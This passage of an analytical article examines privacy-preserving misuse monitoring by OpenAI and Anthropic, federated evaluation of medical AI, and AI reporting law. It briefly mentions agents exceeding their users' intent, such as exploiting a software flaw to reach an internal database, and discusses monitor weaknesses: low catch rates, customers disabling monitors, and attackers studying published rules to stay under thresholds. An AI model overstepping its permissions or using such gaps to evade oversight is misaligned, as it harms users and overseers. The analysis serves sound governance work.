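| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | The customer's infrastructure under ZDR; in another version, OpenAI's servers | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What automated systems read | Related requests and responses over time | A rolling window of requests and responses |
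| What the developer's staff receive | The category and severity of an alert | No content; the announcement mentions no alert to Anthropic |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review on Anthropic's side |
| What happens on appeal | The customer may send OpenAI evidence from its own records | The announcement sets out no procedure |

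The main difference is who learns of an alert. OpenAI gets a short signal it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic sends its flags straight to the customer, whose security team can load them into the software it already uses to track threats. Anthropic probably keeps some signal too, because under ordinary ZDR terms it retains its safety classifier results to enforce its usage policy. The EFS announcement doesn't say whether the new monitoring adds to those results.

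Customers can also choose EFS's options separately. A customer can move its data to its own cloud account without choosing fully automated review. Anthropic's approved reviewers could then presumably still open a flagged conversation under the June rules. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps all the data within its environment, so Anthropic has less direct access to the evidence than it does on its own platform.

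In both designs, software has to read the unencrypted text to look for patterns. Holding the keys protects a customer from curious employees and from a thief who copies the disks, but not from a fault in software that the customer has given access to the text.

For the version that stores data on its own servers, OpenAI said in August that its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys. After withdrawing ZDR, the company may keep encrypted logs under an arrangement that its documentation now calls Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. These logs are open to human review if the law requires it, but it is unclear how staff would review them without the keys. Perhaps the customer would have to unlock them.

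### What an alert leaves out

Misuse detection looks for a few dangerous accounts among many harmless ones, while an evaluation is meant to forecast how a model will behave with all users. If an insurance clerk asks the model to summarise a claim and it gets a figure wrong, a monitor for cyberattacks will not flag the error.

Suppose a bank sends a million requests in a month and OpenAI receives 12 alerts, ten for hacking and two for stolen credentials, with a severity for each. OpenAI knows the number of requests from billing, so it can calculate a rate of 12 alerts per million. It doesn't know whether the people involved were programmers, cashiers or thieves, or what the other 999,988 requests were about. It therefore can't reweight its tests to match the bank's use, because it would need to know the mix of ordinary requests.

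The 12 alerts don't measure how much misuse occurred. If the bank investigates and finds that six of them are real, the total for that month still depends on what share of misuse the monitor catches. There were ten cases if it catches 60%, and 200 if it catches 3%.

To tell these apart, somebody would have to check requests that the monitor had *not* flagged. With 200 real cases, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would contain about two. Finding them would be slow even with a grading model, and the model's false alarms could easily outnumber them. Ordinary mistakes are much easier to measure because a modest random sample of requests is enough, and a developer would learn more about its product's performance from that sample than from years of alerts.

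OpenAI's documentation says that under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. If OpenAI draws the sample at random and has good graders, it could estimate how much misuse its monitor misses. With different graders, it could also count wrong answers, though the stated purpose is safety review. The documentation doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses the sample.

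Alerts are more useful for evaluation when they concern the model's own conduct. According to Pogorelec, EFS can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI used the replays of coding tasks described earlier to predict how often an agent would do things its user would object to, but it could check the prediction only against its own employees' use. If alerts about such behaviour doubled across hundreds of customers after a new release, the developer would have a rough outside check on its predictions. Even one confirmed case would prove that the behaviour happens outside the laboratory, although without the conversation the developer would have to work out how to reproduce it.

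### Whether the results may inform evaluations

Neither company says in its announcement whether it may use aggregate results, such as the number of alerts per category, to design or check evaluations. Both do repeat their usual promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. Under EFS, Anthropic doesn't train its classifiers on the data either, according to Pogorelec.

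These promises don't make clear whether a developer may use a count of alerts to improve a test. A count is not training data in the usual sense, but OpenAI's standard API terms also restrict using customers' data to improve its models. A customer that adopted one of these systems to keep the developer from seeing its data might also be surprised to find its alerts in a safety report, even if only as part of a total.

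Anthropic's promise about classifiers makes their mistakes harder to correct. If a classifier keeps flagging a hospital's toxicology team, its makers could normally improve it by training it on those mistakes. Under EFS they can't use the hospital's conversations for this, so they would need to invent similar examples or persuade the hospital to donate some real ones.

Still, these systems could make it easier for a bank to replay its own requests with an unreleased model, as suggested earlier. A bank with EFS already has a rolling store of those requests in its own cloud account, connected to the developer's (or the cloud provider's) software. Replays would require new software and new contract terms, as well as a longer history to compare seasons.

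### False alarms that the developer can't inspect

Anthropic says that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under both designs, those reviewers now work for the customer. Help Net Security says that heads of security at regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says he thinks OpenAI's design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verification, because the customer holds the case while the vendor holds only the alert.

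Imagine that a drug company's chemists ask about nerve toxins while developing an antidote, and OpenAI receives a severe biology alert. Nobody at OpenAI can read the chemists' questions. The drug company can appeal by sending the relevant records, but these describe an unannounced drug, the sort of information it chose ZDR to protect. It must either reveal its research or risk losing access to the model. If OpenAI acts on every severe alert, it will punish honest customers, but if it accepts every explanation, dishonest customers can keep their access by inventing a plausible one.

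The developer can't tell how good the monitor is from one customer's verdicts on its alerts. If a firm dismisses 95 of 100 alerts, the monitor may be bad or the firm may be careless, and the developer sees the same number either way. It could learn more by comparing similar firms. If nine banks dismiss about half of their alerts and a tenth dismisses nearly all, the developer has reason to look more closely at the tenth.

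### Customers with reasons to stay quiet

A company usually wants to know about a stolen key, because it is the victim and may be paying for the thief's requests. It has less reason to be candid when the alert concerns its own staff or agents. An employee who used the model to break into a rival's network, or an agent that damaged a supplier's systems, could expose the company to lawsuits and regulatory action. Its security team might fix the problem without telling anyone.

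OpenAI's design guards against this better, because the developer learns that there was an alert whatever the customer does. Under EFS the flag goes to the customer, and the announcement doesn't say what happens if the customer ignores it. Examiners may ask to see a bank's records, but a small software firm probably has no comparable oversight.

The worst case is a customer that is the attacker, because it would control the storage, access rules and keys, and might cut off the monitor. If the developer noticed, it could refuse further requests, since it or its cloud partner still runs the model. Restricting these systems to approved customers makes a sham company less likely to gain access, but doesn't protect against someone taking over an approved company's account.

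### Updating the monitor

Attackers change their methods, so the developer has to keep updating the software that looks for them. The abstract for *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each party must trust.

An update to a monitor can change what data leaves the customer's environment. Suppose version 12 reports a category and a severity, and version 13 also reports the three most suspicious words. A customer that approved version 12 would want to know about the change. Protected hardware of the kind Google uses for its Recorder statistics can prove which version is running. But as Mithril Security's *Confidential computing* explains, this check only confirms that the code is the expected version and hasn't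 been tampered with. Someone still has to read the code to find out whether it is safe.

The start-up Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected hardware, publishes its code and says in its *Security and Privacy FAQ* that its software checks on every connection that the hardware is running that code. Its safeguards may pass on a violation flag and a conversation's identification number, but not the conversation. Publishing the code is harder for a monitor meant to catch skilled attackers, who could study the rules and stay just inside them. A compromise would be to publish the code that controls what may leave the customer's environment, and let only an independent auditor read the code that flags suspicious activity.

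The problem may soon extend from the monitor to the model itself. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI began a trial in which a few customers' requests stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware that OpenAI can't look into. Any safety check that reads those requests would have to run inside that hardware too, and the customer would have to trust each new version of the check.

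Customers could insist on time to examine each update, but a bank that takes three weeks to do so is unprotected during that time against whatever the update was meant to catch. Updates also make alert counts harder to compare over time. If alerts rise from 12 a month to 30 just after a new version of the monitor arrives, people may be misusing the model more, or the monitor may have become more sensitive. The customer can investigate by running the old and new versions on the same week of stored requests and comparing the number of alerts.

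## What data should developers and deployers share, and what would make them do it?

A customer that can compare two monitors on its own stored requests can also test a model on them and send the developer only the score. The developer would learn less than from reading the requests, but the customer would disclose much less. Proposals for sharing data differ mainly in whether the deployer sends out a score, a table that breaks down use and errors, or the records themselves.

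The dental-booking assistant described earlier is a test case for each of them. Its developer measured a 4% error rate on 500 tidy requests. In use, a fifth of messages come from people in pain at night, and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong.

### Scores without records

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) presents an open system for testing medical AI at many hospitals without gathering their data in one place, an approach called *federated evaluation*. Test designers package each test in containers, bundles of software that run the same way on different computers. The containers prepare the hospital's data, run the models and calculate the scores. After an administrator approves the test, each hospital runs it on its own machines.

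With MedPerf, every hospital runs the same scoring code. This would have helped with the sepsis audits, where researchers used different definitions and time windows and got very different results. But hospitals also record the same facts in different ways, and *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf has no complete system for translating between them, so the designer of each test has to write the conversion. The designer also can't browse a hospital's data to see whether it suits the test, and the hospital's staff must run the test. FL-Net is a platform for training models across hospitals, so some of the paper's other criticisms concern training, which MedPerf was not built for.

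For the dental assistant, a minimal report could be this short:

- Version 3.2, September, 40,000 requests received.
- Staff graded a random sample of 400.
- 36 answers were wrong, 354 were right, and staff couldn't grade ten.

The error rate among the graded answers is 36 out of 390, or 9.2%, and the true rate is probably between 6% and 12%. The report should mention the ten ungraded answers, because if all of them were wrong, the rate in the sample would be 11.5%. The developer can now replace its 4% with a measured figure for this chain of clinics. But it still doesn't know what went wrong, or what error rate to expect at another chain that gets fewer messages at night.

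Even a small report like this requires somebody to decide which answers were right. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to do without that step. At two British hospital groups, they ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products, as if the products were in daily use. The X-rays stayed at the hospitals, and a central dashboard received only totals. The system watched for three kinds of change:

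- X-rays that looked unlike the rest, often because of poor image quality
- a rise or fall in how often the AI reported each finding, after allowing for patients' age and sex
- a change in how often human readers accepted the AI's output

The second check raised an alarm when a doubling or halving of a finding's odds fitted the data better than no change did. The researchers set the threshold so that, for a stable product, each finding had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings stayed stable. The check is useful as a warning system, but it can't correct a test score, because a product that has always missed a third of collapsed lungs will look stable.

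In the third check, four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions in three months. Their agreement with the AI held steady at one site and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues suggest that the readers may have been growing too trusting. The readers may also have learned when the AI was right, and the study can't distinguish the two without correct answers for the X-rays. The platform deletes its raw data after 30 days, and the team extracted one site's data too late to repeat two of the three analyses there. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

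### A national registry of radiology AI

Hospitals need something to compare their scores with. Professional bodies have begun to fill gaps in regulators' databases, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Most of their registries are product directories. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists, for example, lists AI products and where hospitals have deployed them. The American College of Radiology (ACR) goes further by collecting results from use in its Assess-AI registry.

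A hospital sends Assess-AI the AI's output, details of the scan, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* says the hospital must remove identifying details first, and that the scan date is the only protected health information the registry needs. A language model then reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. Assess-AI compares that answer with the AI's output and calculates how often they agree, which it calls the concordance rate. The hospital therefore shares whole reports rather than only results, although the ACR says the language model's supplier can't use them.

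By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including blood clots in the lung and fractures of the neck, according to ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI*. Developers as well as hospitals are meant to get performance reports, which ACR says will help developers improve later versions.

Like overall accuracy, a concordance rate can mislead when a condition is rare. If radiologists report bleeding in 20 of 1,000 head scans, an AI that never flags anything scores 98%, while a far more useful one that flags 18 of the 20, along with 30 other scans, scores only 96.8%. A minimal report should therefore give four counts:

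| | Radiologist reported bleeding | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 18 | 30 |
| AI did not flag it | 2 | 950 |

A developer can work out from these figures that the AI caught 90% of the reported cases and that radiologists agreed with 37.5% of its alarms. The developer could then correct the predictive value from its own test, which may have used a much larger share of scans with bleeding.

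The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard for judging the AI. The ACR calls it "surrogate ground truth", partly because the language model can misread it. A bigger problem is that the radiologist may have seen the AI's output before writing the report. If radiologists come to trust the AI more, as Luis and colleagues suspect happened at one of their sites, concordance will rise even though the AI has not improved. A registry could check for this by having a second radiologist read a small random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output.

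Comparisons with other hospitals also need care. According to ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), a hospital sees its own rate next to the national rate for the same product, with a 95% confidence interval around the national figure. That interval reflects uncertainty in the national rate, not how much a small hospital's rate varies by chance. If the national rate is 95%, give or take 0.2 points, a hospital with agreement on 92 of 100 scans falls well outside the interval. But its true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%, so it may be no different from the national rate.

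When disagreements increase, the hospital can export the cases, match them to its own patients behind its firewall and look for the cause, without identifying the patients to the registry.

### Which requests go wrong

If the dental clinics break down their results by type of message, the developer can use them in places other than those clinics.

| Type of message | Received | Graded | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
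| At night, from someone in pain | 8,000 | 200 | 60 |
| All others | 32,000 | 200 | 8 |

The clinics graded equal numbers of each type of message to get a reliable error rate for the rarer type, so the developer needs the "received" column to weight the results. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%. The developer can also use the breakdown to forecast the rate elsewhere. At a chain where only 5% of messages come from people in pain at night, it would expect an error rate of about 5.3%, if the messages within each type are similar to those at the clinics.

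Different companies often hold the facts needed for such a table. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide these facts into three groups. Model hosts, which run the models on their servers, can count requests by industry and region. Companies that build applications on the models know what people use them for and which tools the AI can operate. Information about harm comes from incident reports, surveys and public statistics.

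Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these sources because each is much less informative alone. For example, a host's report that recruiters send a model ten million requests a month doesn't show whether the model treats applicants fairly. If applicants file 50 complaints, nobody can tell whether that is a lot without knowing how heavily the model is used. An investigator who had both figures and a record of which products use the model could work out which product to examine.

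They compare this with medicines, where the FDA connects doctors' observations of individual patients with effects across the population. They also suggest two British models for collecting the data. In one, payment companies give the Office for National Statistics regular totals. In the other, a 2017 law lets that office require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary sharing is quicker to start, but the companies that share the most may not be typical.

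Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose whom they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects. They want deployers to disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system. If a developer learned that a third of its users were teenagers, it would know to include more teenagers in its test, though these disclosures wouldn't produce an error rate.

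### Incident reports

Companies are more used to reporting incidents than ordinary errors, and an incident report can reveal a failure that no tester thought of. A developer can add that case to its next test, but it can't use a count of incidents to correct a failure rate unless it also knows how much people used the system.

US road safety data shows the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports don't adjust for exposure (how much the cars drove). Suppose one company reports 12 crashes and another reports 30. If the first drove two million miles and the second ten million, the second had half as many crashes per mile.

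Crash reports are hard to compare for reasons besides exposure. Several reports can describe one crash, early reports may be wrong, and companies differ in how much they find out. A company whose cars send it live data probably hears about minor collisions that a rival without live data would miss, so better monitoring can make its cars look more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses such data to compare systems should first write an "evaluation contract" that sets out the ability to be measured, the outcome to be counted, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data came about and the baseline for comparison. For the dental assistant, the contract could specify the share of booking requests that end in the wrong appointment, in a random sample of requests at 30 clinics, compared with the share when receptionists answer.

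A minimal incident report for the assistant would give the version, what happened, how the clinic found out, and the number of requests that month. For example, a clinic might report that the assistant told two patients with facial swelling to wait a week, that the clinic learned of both cases through complaints, and that there were 40,000 requests that month. This would give the developer a case to test and a lower limit on the error rate. The actual rate could be higher because other patients may not have complained.

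### Letting an outsider read the records

Even if a developer knows that night-time messages fail 30% of the time, someone has to read them to find out why. The clinics could send a sample with identifying details removed, or let an outside assessor read the messages on the clinics' own computers and take away only the findings.

Vadlamani and colleagues describe auditors of this kind as trusted third parties with partial access. They see more than researchers who can only send a system questions but less than the developer's own staff. Regulators may have similar access and may also review logs.

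The assessor has to read successes as well as failures. Suppose 41 of the 60 failed messages contain a misspelt symptom. That sounds like the cause, but perhaps most people in pain misspell things. A useful report would cover all 200 graded messages:

| | Messages | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom misspelt | 61 | 41 | 67% |
| No misspelt symptom | 139 | 19 | 14% |

The developer can now write its own misspelt messages, add them to the test in the right proportion and check whether its fix works, without seeing any patient's words. It does have to trust the assessor's reading of the patients' messages, so a second assessor should check some of them.

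### What the law requires

A Google-led framework for evaluating health AI suggests that, after release, developers should track changes in the product's performance, while the organisations that adopt it should check how safe it is in their own work. But Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also warn that data stuck in separate organisations may limit this monitoring. European law divides the work in a similar way and has the same weakness.

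The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. Under the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This is called *post-market monitoring*. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The article doesn't give the provider a right to demand data from deployers, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers.

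Deployers must monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and tell providers and authorities about risks or incidents, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* adds that deployers must inform providers "where relevant" for the provider's monitoring. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank might break that rule if it assesses farmers with a credit model built for salaried workers.

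These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, citing late technical standards among its reasons. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the deployer's duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

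The delay leaves time to fix the main gap. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Deployers across Europe will have a reason to record how many cases the system handled, how many were checked, how those were chosen and how many of them were wrong if the template includes fields for this information. If it includes only a description of the monitoring process, providers can comply without learning their error rate.

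AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* sets a separate rule for serious incidents. A provider must report one as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally within 15 days of the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becoming aware of it. The authorities get a description of the incident but not necessarily the number of times people used the system safely.

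General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under other parts of the Act and a voluntary code of practice. The code binds the model developers that sign it, but not their customers. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it covers documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates, but such rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without defining the terms. Raman and colleagues add that the code focuses more on serious incidents than on the combined effect of many small biases.

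In the United States, the FDA requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* notes that the FDA and EU device law set surveillance requirements for manufacturers, while hospitals have a collection of standards and frameworks. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in use, but the request does not require anyone to do anything.

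California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers of advanced models and cover rare events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Neither law requires a bank or clinic to report ordinary errors.

| Rule | Who must act | Data on ordinary performance | Incidents | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Covered by Article 73 | Not specified |
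| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must monitor, and inform the provider where relevant | Yes | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly the provider | No | Yes, normally within 15 days | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Model developers that sign | Some monitoring | Serious ones | Not specified |
| FDA device reporting | Mainly the manufacturer | No | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | No |
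| California and New York | Largest model developers | No | Critical safety incidents | No |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring exposure data, because performance is hard to analyse without knowing how many cases there were. The other rules mostly produce lists of things that went wrong.

### Planning the data before launch

Companies can't share data they never recorded. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces technical failings that can put a company in breach of the AI Act to the stage at which they arise. Gaps in accuracy measurement and logging mostly come from decisions made before launch. Examples are logs that omit the system version, and products that were tested thoroughly in the laboratory but never set up to be measured in use.

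The authors, who work for the travel-technology company Amadeus, then used questionnaires about nine AI systems to test a tool for finding such gaps. Seven of the nine had gaps in more than one area. Nine is too few to show how common the problem is, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that.

The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender that buys a credit model and waits a year to see who repays. Before launch, the lender and the developer should agree to record the model's version, the score, the decision and the later repayments, and to keep these records long enough to link them. The records won't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender could approve a small random share of borderline applicants, at some cost in bad loans.

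Companies' existing record-keeping policies may not cover their AI systems' logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have rules for keeping records, but often can't show that the rules cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Disclosing changes and protecting testers

An error rate measured in October says little about the system in November if the developer has changed it in between. Abraham and Bucknall, who found that no developer they studied lets outsiders confirm which version is running, propose three triggers to replace vague words like "substantial":

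- If a change shifts the model's abilities or its refusals beyond a set limit, or adds a dangerous ability, the developer must evaluate the model again in full.
- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit, the developer must update the documentation.
- If the developer changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing, it must record and disclose that within a fixed time.

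The last trigger would help deployers most, because they would know when to grade a new sample. But companies adjust system prompts often, so it would also produce many notices, and a clinic can't retest every week. A short notice listing the kinds of request a change could affect would be more useful than a bare log.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could keep a model's behavior stable on the fixed prompts while it changes on others. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

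They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. In July 2025, Anthropic enforced the kind of restrictive terms of service described earlier when it cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause about competing products. According to news reports at the time, Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking. The proposed protection probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI, because it could require testers to have no commercial purpose, publish their methods and notify the developer.

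That condition might also exclude a bank that tests a model before buying it, although the bank has one of the best reasons to test. Deployers should therefore insist on a contract that lets them test the product on their own cases and share the results with other customers.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy law is the objection companies raise most readily to sharing data. It is strongest against sharing records and much weaker against reporting that 36 of 390 answers were wrong. Counts for small groups can still identify people, however. If a clinic reports one failure among two messages in Welsh, its staff may know who wrote them.

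Checking for bias is harder because it may require data on race or health. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers of high-risk systems also rely on an existing legal basis for using such data, where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A hospital that relies on it must still meet strict safeguards. The hospital could make the comparison itself and send the developer only the error rate for each group.

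Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to sharing summaries. Stein and colleagues accept that figures on use by industry or region could reveal market openings to competitors, but they argue that publishing some of this information may encourage useful competition. They also warn that keeping all of it confidential can create a conflict for the regulator between companies' commercial interests and public safety.

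Developers often don't need the data that deployers want to keep secret. A developer can estimate an error rate from a random sample using the number of graded answers and the number of errors, without knowing the total number of requests. For example, a chip designer could report 11 errors in 200 graded answers without revealing how heavily its engineers use the model. The total is needed to estimate how many people a fault affected or to combine figures from several companies. A registry could collect the totals in confidence and publish only the combined rate.

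### Liability for what a company learns

A company that looks for errors may find some it must report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the time limit for reporting a serious incident starts when somebody becomes aware of it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that authorities may order measures, including a recall, within seven days of a report. So lawyers may well advise a client not to grade a random sample unless it has to.

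The duty to monitor partly addresses this. Once Articles 26 and 72 apply, a company that never checked will have trouble explaining why. But a company can monitor in ways that find little, such as waiting for complaints. A specific minimum, such as reviewing 200 randomly chosen cases a year, would be harder to evade.

Stein and colleagues say that an incident-reporting scheme should have a clear purpose, usually learning or accountability. The two can conflict, because people report more freely when they don't expect punishment. One compromise would bar regulators from using routine error rates as evidence of fault but keep full liability for a company that hides a serious incident or ignores a known defect. This protection shouldn't prevent patients and applicants from claiming compensation.

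The Commission's draft guidance would require a provider to tell the authorities before changing a system during an investigation if the change could affect the later analysis. A developer that wants to fix a dangerous fault the same day should therefore notify the authorities and save an exact copy of the old version first.

### Who pays, and who gains

Assess-AI charges between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries. The fee is modest for a hospital, but it doesn't cover the staff who remove patients' details and investigate disagreements. Grading 200 answers at three minutes each takes ten hours, which most small deployers could manage once or twice a year, but following up patients or borrowers takes far more work.

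Raman and colleagues want obligations scoped so they don't overburden organisations with few resources. A law could exempt small deployers from grading but require each one to let a shared service draw a few of its cases. Ten cases from each of 40 clinics would give a useful figure for small clinics in general, but almost no information about any one of them.

Developers gain from better scores, so they could reasonably pay. But Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and New York's bias audits show how much freedom a paid auditor can have. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for a registry or regulator to choose the assessor.

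Sharing deployment data could also strengthen developers that are already dominant. If one company's model runs in 300 hospitals and a rival's in three, the first company will receive a hundred times as many error reports. It can then fix more faults, win more hospitals and receive even more reports. Forbidding the company to use the reports would defeat their purpose, which is to get developers to fix errors.

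Federated evaluation could limit this advantage. A group of hospitals could keep the test on their own computers and let any developer submit a model. A new company would then get a score on the same patients as the market leader, without needing 300 customers first. The hospitals would have to limit the number of attempts, because developers could otherwise use repeated scores to tune their models to the test.

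Deployers have little reason to do any of this just to improve someone else's product. Assess-AI gives hospitals something in return by showing each one how its results compare with the national rate. Large buyers can also bargain. A hospital group could offer a graded sample every quarter in exchange for a lower price, notice of every change and the right to leave the contract if the error rate passes an agreed limit. Medical device makers have a further reason to agree, because the FDA can approve certain planned changes in advance, and they need evidence from use to know which changes to plan.
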